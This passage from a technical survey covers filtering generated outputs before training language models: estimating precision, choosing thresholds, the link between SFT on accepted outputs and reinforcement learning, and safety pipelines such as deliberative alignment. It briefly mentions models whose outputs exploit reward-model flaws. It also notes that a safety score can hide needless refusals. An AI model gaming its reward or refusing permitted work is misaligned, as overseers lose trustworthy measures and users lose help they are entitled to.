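Precision is therefore probably between 74.5% and 85.5%, so a training set of 100,000 accepted outputs would probably contain between 14,500 and 25,500 bad ones. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels. The formula fails when precision is near 100%. If all 200 outputs are good, it gives a margin of zero, even though up to about 1.5% of the accepted outputs could still be bad.

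A sample of accepted outputs can't show how many good ones the filter rejected. To estimate that, the developer has to label a sample of everything the generator produced. The filter from the earlier table accepts 45% of outputs, so 200 such labels would include only about 90 accepted outputs. The margin on precision would grow to about 8 points, and the margin on recall would be about 7 points.

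### Choosing the Apertus classifier

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how the Apertus developers chose a classifier. Volunteers labelled a representative subset of the data through a web application. The developers tested several classifiers against those labels, picked one built on the language model Qwen3-32B, and ran it on the whole dataset.

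This classifier sorts prompts rather than outputs, separating ideologically controversial ones from the rest so that the developers can score responses to each group differently. According to *Apertus*, it matched 73% of 800 human labels, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 76%. The true figure may be slightly lower, because the developers used the same labels to choose the best of several models and prompts.

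The classifier's 73% accuracy is higher than the 66% rate at which two volunteers agreed with each other, but lower than the 83% average rate at which volunteers agreed with the majority. If the 800 labels are majority votes, the 83% is the closer comparison, although it favours the volunteers because each one's vote counts towards the majority. Accuracy also doesn't show what share of the prompts marked controversial really were, which would require counting false positives and false negatives separately.

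### Rechecking the filter on another generator

A well-calibrated filter can become miscalibrated when the generator changes. Suppose 40% of a generator's outputs are good, and outputs that score 0.9 are good 90% of the time. A weaker generator produces good outputs only 10% of the time, but the score distributions for good and bad outputs stay the same. The odds that an output is good before filtering fall from 2:3 to 1:9, a factor of six. The odds at a score of 0.9 fall by the same factor, from 9:1 to 1.5:1, so only 60% of those outputs are good.

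If the filter's error rates really do stay the same, a developer can correct for this without new labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 to recover the base rate:

$$\text{base rate} = \frac{\text{acceptance rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For the filter in the earlier table, this is (0.45 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or 40%, which is correct. But the TPR and FPR are estimated from human labels, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out that running the judge on more outputs doesn't make these estimates more certain.

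A classifier's error rates can also vary widely between generators. Fiedler had the model Mistral Large judge biology answers from two generators of similar ability, with the final answer letter removed. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, and it accepted more than 60% of the wrong answers from both. At those rates, filtering would raise the share of correct answers from 72% to about 81% for Qwen 2.5, but only from 77% to about 79% for Gemma 3. A developer who tested the filter only on Qwen 2.5 would greatly overestimate its benefit on Gemma 3.

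The correction made the estimate less accurate when Fiedler applied Qwen 2.5's error rates to both models. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw decisions put it 12.7 points behind, and the corrected figures put it 33 points behind. The judge was instructed to assess whether the reasoning was sound and sufficient, so some of its apparent mistakes may be correct answers that it rejected for thin reasoning. A filter with the same instructions would still discard those answers.

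Better generators make mistakes that are harder to find. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 judges with 15 generators and found that weak generators more often made obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, which judges caught more easily. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern in difficult mathematics, where three judges all caught errors more easily when the weakest of the three generators made them.

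Pipelines that never switch to another model still face this problem, since each round of training changes the generator. In *I2D2*, the share of true statements before filtering rose from 45% to 62% over three rounds. Bhagavatula and colleagues describe training the critic on newly labelled statements in every round. Checking precision alone takes fewer labels. At $0.67 each, the price of a summary comparison, 200 labels would cost $134 a round.

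## Setting the confidence threshold

A developer must choose the score an output needs to pass the filter. Raising this threshold lets through fewer bad outputs (a lower FPR), but also fewer good ones (a lower TPR). Precision depends on both rates and on the base rate of good outputs.

Suppose a generator produces N outputs with a base rate of b. The filter accepts b × TPR × N good outputs and (1 − b) × FPR × N bad ones. Dividing the good ones by the total cancels N:

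$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \cdot \text{TPR}}{b \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-b) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Take a filter with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and run it on 1,000 outputs at three base rates:

| Base rate | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 20 | 97% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Filtering multiplies the odds that an output is good by TPR / FPR, which is nine here. On easy prompts the odds rise from 4:1 to 36:1, and on hard prompts from 1:9 to 1:1. To reach 36:1 on the hard prompts, the ratio would have to be 324, which requires an FPR below 0.3% if the TPR is 0.9.

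A single global threshold lets in more errors on hard prompts. Suppose the pool has 1,000 outputs to easy prompts, 80% of them good, and 1,000 to hard prompts, 10% of them good. A filter that accepts 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones will accept 920 outputs, of which 88% are good. But 90 of the 110 bad outputs it accepts answer hard prompts, and they make up half of the hard-prompt outputs the model is trained on. A developer who checks precision only on the whole pool will miss this.

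The example assumes that the filter's error rates are the same on both kinds of prompt. A filter that gave lower scores to outputs from hard prompts would do better, while one that made more errors on those outputs would do worse.

### Five versions of one corpus

In an early and unusually complete test of thresholds, West and colleagues tried four on all 6.5 million of GPT-3's statements, each of which links an event to an inference, such as "X starts running, so X gets in shape". They had trained the critic on 8,000 of the 10,000 human judgements and held back the rest for tuning and testing. To measure precision, they had three crowd workers rate each statement in a sample and took the majority view.

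| Statements kept | Precision | Implied recall | Implied FPR | Diverse share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million (no filter) | 78.5% | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| 5.1 million | 88.4% | 88% | 42% | 72% |
| 4.4 million | 91.5% | 79% | 27% | 74% |
| 3.0 million | 95.3% | 56% | 10% | 78% |
| 2.5 million | 96.4% | 47% | 6% | 80% |

The implied figures are calculated from the rounded corpus sizes, not measured. For example, 2.5 million statements at 96.4% precision contain about 2.4 million good ones, or 47% of the 5.1 million good ones in the unfiltered corpus. The few statements that raters couldn't judge count as bad.

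Each further tightening of the threshold removed more good statements for every bad one. The mildest threshold removed about 800,000 bad statements and 600,000 good ones. Reducing the remaining set from 3.0 million to 2.5 million statements removed only about 50,000 bad ones and about 450,000 good ones.

The share of diverse statements rose from 68% to 80%, although the team had worried that the critic would keep only safe, similar ones. They counted a statement as diverse if its wording overlapped little with other inferences of the same type about the same event. They suggest that GPT-3 may default to common sentence structures when it writes something inconsistent, which would make those statements easy for the critic to detect.

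The rise in the share of diverse statements is probably due in part to there being fewer statements to compare. GPT-3 wrote inferences of seven types for each of its 165,000 events, and each pairing of event and type had about 5.6 statements before filtering and 2.2 after the strictest cut. A statement is more likely to count as diverse when there are fewer others it could overlap with, so deleting statements at random would have had a similar effect. The number of diverse statements fell from 4.38 million to 2.0 million. Word overlap also can't detect other kinds of lost variety.

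The researchers then finetuned GPT-2 XL, a model about a hundredth the size of GPT-3, on several of these corpora. Workers judged each student's inferences on 1,000 test prompts:

| Training corpus | Statements | Precision of corpus | Student's outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3, moderate filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
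| GPT-3, strictest filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

GPT-3 itself scored 73.3% on the same test. Each student's rate has a margin of error of a little over two points, so the moderately filtered corpus may be no better than the human-written one. The gain from the strictest filter is more convincing, especially since that student saw fewer examples (every student went through its corpus once).

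A simple rule helps explain why discarding so many good statements could pay. Suppose a good example adds one unit of benefit and a bad one does h units of harm. An output with a calibrated score of s is then worth keeping if:

$$s - (1-s)h > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad s > \frac{h}{1+h}$$

The threshold should be 0.5 if a bad example does as much harm as a good one does good, and 0.9 if it does nine times as much harm. About 85% of the statements that the moderate filter kept but the strictest filter removed were good, yet the student improved when they were removed. By this rule, a bad statement must have done at least 5.7 times as much harm as a good one did good.

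That ratio is plausible for a corpus of millions, where one more correct statement adds little. With a few thousand examples, each good one adds more, so the best threshold is probably lower.

### When strictness stops paying

West and colleagues got their best student model from their strictest filter, so their results don't show when a stricter filter stops helping. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) tests a wider range of thresholds in a simulation with 10,000 artificial data pairs, of which 30% were sound. Without filtering, the trained model's error was 16.5 (in ten-thousandths). The error was between 8.7 and 9.9 when 20% to 50% of the pairs were kept, 11.8 when 10% were kept, and 28.8 when 1% were kept. The exact threshold therefore mattered little over a wide range, but keeping only 1% was worse than not filtering. The trained model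 was not a language model, so these percentages may not apply to language models.

The clearest test for language models comes from *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025). The filter scored each solution by the share of unit tests it passed. Unit tests are small programs that check whether code gives the right result on a particular input. The researchers tried six thresholds from 10% to 100%, and for each one they finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 accepted solutions and a fixed set of other data. Thresholds of 60% to 80% worked best in most programming languages, ahead of the usual requirement that code pass every test.

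When the team required solutions to pass two tests instead of one, the finetuned model solved 3 percentage points more problems on its first attempt. Requiring three or four tests made it worse. Every training set was the same size, so a lack of data doesn't explain the decline. The extra tests disproportionately removed harder problems, which is a more likely reason. In another comparison, models trained on sets with 40% hard problems scored an average of 6 points higher than those trained on sets with 20%.

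The automatic tests were also unreliable. Human experts wrote their own tests for 300 of the Python solutions, and 49% of the solutions that had failed the automatic tests passed the junior experts' tests. A 100% threshold therefore probably rejected many correct programs.

Relaxing the threshold helped only when the tests were good. On a difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold from 100% to 70% gained about a point with tests written to cover unusual cases, but lost half a point with the simplest tests. Correctness still mattered. Gureja and colleagues found 41,000 problems for which they had both a passing and a failing solution, and training on the passing solutions gave results 3 points better than training on the failing ones.

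The best threshold also depends on how many candidates there are. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer mathematics questions and judge its own solutions. The model checked whether each solution answered the question asked, whether it contained errors, and whether it was complete and correct. Each check was run one, three or five times, and a solution had to pass every time.

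Requiring a solution to pass repeated checks works like raising the threshold. Suppose each check passes a good solution 98% of the time and a bad one 70% of the time. If the verdicts were independent, one round of three checks would accept 94% of good solutions and 34% of bad ones, while five rounds would accept 74% and 0.5%. Verdicts from the same model tend to be correlated, so the real filter separates good solutions from bad ones less well than these figures suggest.

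The researchers trained the model on the accepted solutions and tested it on two mathematics contests. The gains below are in percentage points, added across the two:

| Candidates per question | One round of checks | Three rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.4 | +7.1 | +3.0 |
| 4 | +6.4 | +8.7 | +7.4 |
| 8 | +7.1 | +8.1 | +16.7 |

Training on unfiltered solutions gained 4.7. The strictest filter did worse than that with one candidate per question, probably because it left too few examples, but it did best with eight.

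The size of the last gain is doubtful because most of the jump from 8.1 to 16.7 came from one contest, and contests have few questions. On the four problem sets that Lee and Liang used to choose between versions of the model, the corresponding gains were 17.8 and 19.9. The same sets do support the pattern for single candidates, where the gain fell from 17.5 with one round to 11.0 with five.

*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount kept instead. It ranked a model's answers to mathematics and science questions by quality, then trained a student on the top 10%, the top 20% and so on up to the full set. Performance tended to rise, fall as worse answers were added, and rise again once there was enough data. But the filter's total score could take only six values, so at least four of the nine cutoffs below the full set must have separated answers with the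 same score. Some of the rises and falls may reflect which tied answers happened to be ranked first.

### Prompts with no accepted output

Strictness has another cost that average precision doesn't show. If the filter accepts a share a of the outputs to a prompt, the chance that it rejects all n candidates is (1 − a)ⁿ. The table compares the filter from the start of this section with a stricter one, using 12 candidates per prompt:

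| | Lenient (TPR 90%, FPR 10%) | Strict (TPR 50%, FPR 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, easy prompts | 97% | 99.5% |
| Precision, hard prompts | 50% | 85% |
| Easy prompts with no accepted output | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Hard prompts with no accepted output | 9% | 48% |

The strict filter removes nearly half of the hard prompts and almost none of the easy ones. Generating 30 candidates instead of 12 would reduce the share of hard prompts removed to 16%, but would take two and a half times as much compute for generation.

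West and colleagues note that their critic may reject every inference for some events. Some of GPT-3's events made little sense, such as a person having a fire in the bath, and losing those does no harm. But if a filter rejects every output on a difficult subject that users ask about, the student learns nothing about that subject from the filtered data.

Filtering doesn't always deplete rare prompt types. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) generated 31,777 question-and-answer pairs about German law, and an LLM judge kept 23,905, including all 441 of the rarest and hardest type, which combine several sections of law. All 441 may have passed because the generator was instructed to write nothing if it couldn't construct a valid question of this type. The judge may also have been unable to find the mistakes in them.

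Training on the filtered pairs raised one model's score on open questions about the German civil code from 36.8% to 76.4%. Bashir and colleagues didn't train a model on the unfiltered pairs, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the filter.

### Where filtering added little

*Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (Mehri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included an unfiltered control, and no filtered subset beat it. GPT-4o mini wrote 10,000 instructions and responses, then revised each response. An LLM judge compared each revision with the first draft and kept the roughly 5,000 pairs where it judged the revision better. A model trained on 4,000 of these had a length-adjusted win rate of 42.64% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 43.96% for a model trained on all 10,000.

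With a standard error of about 1.7 points, that is close to a tie. The filtered examples also did better than random subsets, so the judge was selecting for something useful. But it tested whether a revision improved on the draft, and a response can fail that test because the draft was already good. Many of the rejected responses were probably fine. Mehri and colleagues similarly conclude that the rejected responses may still have had training value. In their case, filtering mainly saved training time.

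Poncu, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *C-ing Clearly*, found that the same filter can help one dataset far more than another. They had a model write reports on security flaws in assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs. For one dataset the model saw only the assembly code, and for the other it also saw the original program in the language C. In both, 58–59% of the reports named the correct flaws, and the filter kept only those. A finetuned model's F1 at detecting flaws then changed as follows:

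| Reports written from | Unfiltered | Filtered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly code only | 21.4 | 21.8 | +0.4 |
| Assembly code and C | 18.5 | 24.0 | +5.5 |

The filter discarded about the same share of each dataset, so the acceptance rate can't explain the difference. The quality of the explanations may. The filter checked only whether a report named the right flaw, and the model may have explained flaws better when it had the C code. Poncu and colleagues also used a larger generator, but didn't filter its reports. Those named the correct flaws 97–99% of the time, so a filter would have removed few of them.

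The base rate may also explain a result in *Terminal-Universe* (2026), which is about agents that use the command line. On one set of tasks, the filter kept 72% of the attempts and the trained agent's score only went from 56.0 to 56.4. On a harder set, it kept 49% and the score rose from 53.2 to 55.4. Neither difference clearly exceeds the reported spread of two to three points, but they fit the idea that filtering helps more when more of the outputs are bad.

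West and colleagues had much more room for improvement than Mehri and colleagues. More than a fifth of GPT-3's statements were unacceptable, they had trained their critic on human judgements of acceptability, and 2.5 million examples remained after the strictest filtering.

### Alternatives to one fixed cutoff

Even without differences between prompts, a grade such as 3 out of 5 can mean very different things with different judges. *Bagpiper* (2026), which describes an audio model, kept training examples whose average grade exceeded 3. With one LLM judge, this threshold kept 75% of the pool. With another, which gave three-quarters of its grades at 4.75 or higher, it kept everything. Keeping a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring outputs avoids this problem, but only if the judge can still rank outputs when its grades are bunched together.

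A coarse scale can also limit how strict the threshold can be. *DKL* (2026) used an LLM judge to grade question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and kept only those that scored 10. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as badly formed. The other 29% had the top grade, so no higher threshold could remove them.

A developer can set a different threshold for each type of prompt. Applying the strict filter above to hard prompts and the lenient one to easy prompts raises the precision of the mixed pool from 88% to 96%, but it cuts hard prompts' share of the accepted outputs from 20% to 7%. Generating 1,800 hard outputs instead of 1,000 would bring the number of good hard examples back to 90, with 16 bad ones instead of the original 90.

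*CW-BASS v2* (2026), a method for labelling the parts of an image, adjusts its thresholds in the opposite direction. It sets lower thresholds for classes the model has learned less well, so that it keeps more of their scarcer labels. This protects coverage but lowers precision. The better adjustment for a category depends on whether wrong or missing examples would do more damage there.

A per-prompt quota, such as keeping the best one or two outputs for each prompt as in Lambert's example, keeps every prompt in the training set, but some of those outputs may be bad. If 10% of outputs are good, there is a 28% chance that none of 12 candidates is good, in which case even a perfect ranking would select a bad one. Adding a minimum score avoids this, but some prompts will again be left with no outputs.

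Gureja and colleagues tested something close to this combination. For each problem, an LLM judge picked one solution it considered correct from several. Training on its choices worked about as well as training on solutions that passed the more thorough unit tests, and better than filtering with the simplest tests. The two filters mostly selected different solutions, with only about a third of the data in common.

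Quotas can also apply to categories. *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (2025) describes an experiment with 200 synthetic examples. The researchers removed examples in the wrong category, kept a limited number of the best-scoring ones in each category, and cut further in the categories that scored worst. The 68 that remained improved the finetuned model's performance by 1.9%.

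**Weighting by score.** Instead of discarding outputs, a developer can make each one count in proportion to its score, with the kind of weighted sum used in *Beyond Human Data*:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i w_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here w is the weight of output y to prompt x, and π is the model being trained.

Suppose five outputs have a calibrated score of 0.9 and five have 0.3. With equal weights, 40% of the training signal comes from bad outputs. Weighting outputs by their scores lowers this to 25%, and squaring the scores first lowers it to 16%. A cutoff at 0.8 lowers it to 10%, but discards a quarter of the good outputs, which weighting would keep.

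*RESTRAIN* (2025) trains a model by reinforcement learning without an answer key. The model answers each question several times, and each distinct answer is weighted according to how often it appears. Giving rare answers the same weight as common ones made training unstable, and it eventually failed. The method still has a threshold for penalising the model when its answers agree too little, and accuracy suffered when this was too lenient or too strict. Since the failed run gave every answer equal weight, it doesn't show whether weighting is better than a well-chosen cutoff.

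## Training on the outputs that pass

After filtering, the pipeline trains the model to make each accepted output more probable. The model learns whatever the accepted outputs have in common, including traits that the filter did not check for.

### What the model imitates

Write π₀(y|x) for the chance that the generator answers prompt x with output y, and a(x,y) for the chance that the filter accepts that output. The accepted outputs then follow this distribution:

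$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)$$

Z is the filter's acceptance rate on that prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the generator only ever writes three summaries of the Reddit post about the first date:

| Summary | Generator's probability | Chance of acceptance | Product | Share of accepted outputs |
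|---|---|---|---|---|
| "First ever date" | 20% | 90% | 18% | 45% |
| "Girl I met a few days ago" | 50% | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| A third summary | 30% | 40% | 12% | 30% |

SFT maximises the average log-probability of the accepted outputs, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log \pi(y \mid x)] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

H(q), the entropy of the accepted outputs, doesn't depend on the model π. The KL divergence measures how far π is from q, and it is zero only when the two are identical. A model that fits its training data exactly will therefore write the three summaries 45%, 25% and 30% of the time. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for positive rewards of any size, with each output's share proportional to its probability times its reward.

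If two outputs are equally likely to pass the filter, training does not change the ratio of their probabilities, so if the generator produced one more often than the other before training, it still will afterward.

### The link to reinforcement learning

Now give each output a reward r of 1 if the filter accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward J is then the acceptance rate. Reinforcement learning raises it by following the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters θ increases J fastest:

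$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second step uses the identity ∇π = π∇log π. Rejected outputs contribute nothing because their reward is zero. SFT on accepted outputs from the current model averages the same ∇log π terms over only those outputs, which gives ∇J / Z. For any one prompt, the two methods therefore update the model in the same direction.

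*STaR* (2022) points out this link for a model that trains on its own reasoning when that reasoning leads to the right answer. If a pipeline pools its accepted outputs, a prompt with a 90% acceptance rate counts nine times as much as one with a 10% rate. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) attributes STaR's tendency to ignore the hardest questions to the objective that STaR approximates.

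Giving rejected outputs a reward of −1 instead of 0 would double the expected gradient without changing its direction, because a constant reward has an expected gradient of zero. Rejected outputs can still help when there are only a few samples per prompt, or when the model has changed since it generated them.

The model does change, because pipelines usually make many updates on one batch of outputs. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that SFT on the accepted outputs still raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The proof uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, with u as the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one:

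$$J(\theta) \ \ge\ Z + Z\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If a fixed filter accepts 40% of outputs, a model that perfectly fits the accepted outputs raises this bound from 40% to 77%, while the true acceptance rate rises to 100%.

Training on accepted outputs is no longer equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 if another model wrote the outputs. *GFT* (2026) rewrites the SFT gradient as a policy gradient using importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to stand in for samples from another. An accepted output's effective reward is then the generator's probability of writing it divided by the student's. If the generator writes an output 10% of the time and the student 0.1% of the time, the reward starts at 100 and falls towards 1 as the student's probability rises towards 10%.

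### The odds after each round

If the model fits the accepted outputs exactly, their precision becomes its new base rate, and the next round of filtering multiplies the odds of a good output by TPR / FPR again. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, each round multiplies them by 4.5:

| | Odds of a good output | Good outputs | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 62% |
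| After one round | 6.75 to 1 | 87% | 81% |
| After two rounds | 30.4 to 1 | 97% | 88% |

Real models don't fit their training data exactly, so the gains will usually be smaller. The table also assumes that the filter makes new random errors in each round, which isn't true of a classifier that always labels the same output the same way. With such a classifier, a perfectly fitted model would produce only accepted outputs after one round, so a second round would leave it at 87%.

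Filtering also requires the model to produce some good outputs. If only one output in a thousand is good on some prompt, a batch of 12 candidates will contain a good one about 1% of the time, yet this filter will accept two or three bad ones on average. For hard questions, STaR put the correct answer in the prompt and had the model write reasoning that leads to it.

*RL-STaR* (2024) proves that repeated filtering converges on the best possible reasoner if the starting model is competent enough. It also shows that wrong steps that happen to lead to right answers become rarer in the training data over time. Both results depend on a simplified model of reasoning.

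### What each method does with rejects

The earliest methods, including ReST, discard rejected outputs. STaR generates one answer per question, always picking the most probable next token, and retrains the original model in every round. RAFT (2023) keeps the best of several outputs and continues training the current model. Because generation and training are separate steps, the process needs less memory, and before training, developers can check the filtered dataset for outputs that exploit flaws in the reward model.

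Keeping the best of n outputs, or best-of-n selection, works like a soft threshold that adjusts to each prompt. If F is the share of the generator's outputs to a prompt that score no higher than y, and there are no ties, selection changes the probability of y by this factor:

$$\frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = n F^{\,n-1}$$

With eight candidates, an output at the 90th percentile becomes 3.8 times as likely, and an output at the median becomes one-sixteenth as likely. No output can become more than eight times as likely in one round.

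Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the rejects by pairing each with an accepted output to the same prompt. Its loss has the form of the Bradley-Terry penalty, but it needs no separate reward model:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here y⁺ is the accepted output, y⁻ is the rejected one, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability. Le Roux and colleagues note that the objective can improve even while the accepted output becomes less likely. This happens, for example, if the accepted output's probability halves while the rejected one's falls to a tenth of its original value.

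False negatives do more damage in DPO, since training lowers the probability of a good output instead of just leaving it out. With the filter from the odds table and a base rate of 60%, 16% of rejected outputs are good. If a developer pairs accepted and rejected outputs at random, 73% of pairs will have a good output accepted and a bad one rejected, 2% will have the reverse, and the other 25% will have two good outputs or two bad ones.

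A developer can also use the filter's score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, samples several outputs per prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, its normalized reward is +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all four are right or all are wrong, the prompt has no effect on training.

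Training a model to make rejected outputs less likely can damage it if it has changed since it generated them. Log-probability has a maximum of zero but no minimum, so training may keep lowering a rejected output's log-probability long after the output has become very unlikely. Le Roux and colleagues reduce a rejected output's weight as it becomes less likely under the current model, and train on accepted outputs as in SFT. In their tests on school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than one trained with DPO. A simple policy-gradient method without this safeguard made the model substantially worse.

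### SLiC-HF's comparison

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, tested training that also uses the worse outputs. They used the Reddit posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had published. A model with 770 million parameters wrote eight summaries of each post, and an 11-billion-parameter model trained on the human comparisons ranked them in a knockout tournament.

One version of the smaller model had further SFT on the winning summary alone. Another trained on the pairs from the tournament with this loss, where y_ref is a summary to imitate, such as the winner:

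$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log P(y^+ \mid x) + \log P(y^- \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log P(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

With the margin δ set to 1, the first term penalises the model until the better summary is about 2.7 times as likely as the worse one. The second term keeps it close to text of known quality, with a strength set by λ. The ranking model then compared each version's summaries with ones written by people:

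| Training | Average length in words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original SFT only | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| Further SFT on summaries people had preferred | 31.2 | 51.7% |
| Further SFT on the best of eight | 28.3 | 65.4% |
| Pairs from the same eight | 37.5 | 85.5% |

These win rates probably exaggerate the gain, since the ranking model also selected the training data. But human raters ranked the two models in the same order. On 100 posts, they chose the pair-trained model's summary as best 73% of the time and the best-of-eight model's 5% of the time. The remaining choices were the original SFT model's summary, the human-written summary or no preference. The average quality ratings were closer, at 3.82 and 3.32 out of 5. The pair-trained model also wrote longer summaries, but raters still preferred them when Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar relative length.

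Supervised finetuning (SFT) on the best-scoring output from each set of eight can at best match the best-of-eight distribution, while training with a loss on pairs of outputs can push the model beyond it. Each set also gives seven pairs, made by matching the best output with each of the others, but only one example for SFT.

### When discarding rejects costs little

In mathematics, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found a much smaller benefit from using rejects. A program checked final answers, and the models generated new solutions throughout training. The scores below are average accuracy on three sets of problems:

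| Method | Treatment of wrong answers | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | Discards them | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | Discards them | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Repeated DPO | Pairs them with right answers | 48.8% | Not reported |
| Reinforce | Gives them a reward of −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Gives them a below-average reward | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ adjusts for how the model has changed since it generated the outputs, and it nearly matches GRPO without using any wrong answers. Reinforce, the simplest policy-gradient method, did worse than RAFT++ on both models. Xiong and colleagues found that training on prompts where every answer was wrong could do considerable harm, and they think GRPO beats Reinforce mostly because it skips those prompts. RAFT improved faster in the first 100 to 200 iterations, but GRPO later overtook it as RAFT's outputs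 became less varied.

These results are compatible with SLiC-HF's. Zhao and colleagues generated one batch of summaries before training, whereas Xiong and colleagues kept sampling new outputs from the current model. With fresh outputs, the expected gradient points the same way whether rejected outputs get a reward of −1 or 0, so discarding them should do less harm. The tasks also differ in that a final answer is right or wrong, while a rejected summary may be only slightly worse than the preferred one.

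### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method the company used to train its o-series reasoning models to follow its safety policies. The filtered stage comes between ordinary training and reinforcement learning:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each safety-related prompt, it inserts the relevant policy text into the model's instructions. The model writes out its reasoning, which refers to the policy, and then an answer.
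3. A judge model that also has the policy scores the results, and the pipeline filters out poor ones.
4. OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts and finetunes the model on the reasoning and answers that remain.
5. Reinforcement learning continues the training, with the same judge supplying rewards.

The policy is in the generator's prompt but not in the finished model's, so SFT teaches the model to recall and apply the rules from memory. The process needs no human-written answers, although people write the policies. OpenAI reports that o1 did much better than GPT-4o on its safety tests, but the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

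*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI kept this filter for GPT-5. A judge that is given the policy removes unsafe answers before supervised finetuning. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. For example, a detailed answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety would receive a reward of 0.45, while an answer that offers useful, safe alternatives might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety and receive 0.6.

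In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built an open version with a strict filter. They put a safety policy in DeepSeek-R1's prompt and had it answer 40,961 harmful requests. GPT-4o then graded each response on safety, use of the right rules and quality of reasoning. Only 2,368 responses, under 6%, scored 10 on all three. The team cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly removing examples from overrepresented sources and categories.

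Finetuning on those 1,000 examples raised the average safety score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 45.4% to 93.3%, while its average on reasoning tests fell from 60.4% to 57.4%. The safety score doesn't measure needless refusals, so a model that refused too often could still score well.

The follow-up paper *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) trained six student models on filtered reasoning from seven teachers. The students still gave unsafe answers to some harmful requests. The same classifier filtered the training data and judged the students, so it would have rejected these answers as training examples. Bad examples that slipped past the filter therefore can't easily explain the failures.

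This is probably partly because the students didn't fully learn the new behaviour. When the students answered each request eight times, more than half of the answers were safe for many of the requests they had initially failed. Their internal activations also tended to be closer to those of the student before finetuning when their answers were unsafe. Choosing the answer least like the original model's reduced successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% across three benchmarks, but lowered mathematics scores by 8% and general knowledge scores by 11%.

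The choice of teacher mattered too. A 14-billion-parameter student lost 48% to 57% of its general ability after training on the filtered outputs of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. The filter checked only for safety, so weak reasoning could pass if it ended in a safe answer.

### Separate checks on answers and reasoning

Tencent's pipeline in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* filters outputs between two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage improves the reasoning of a model that already has basic reasoning ability. The improved model then writes four candidate solutions for each question about a physical scene.

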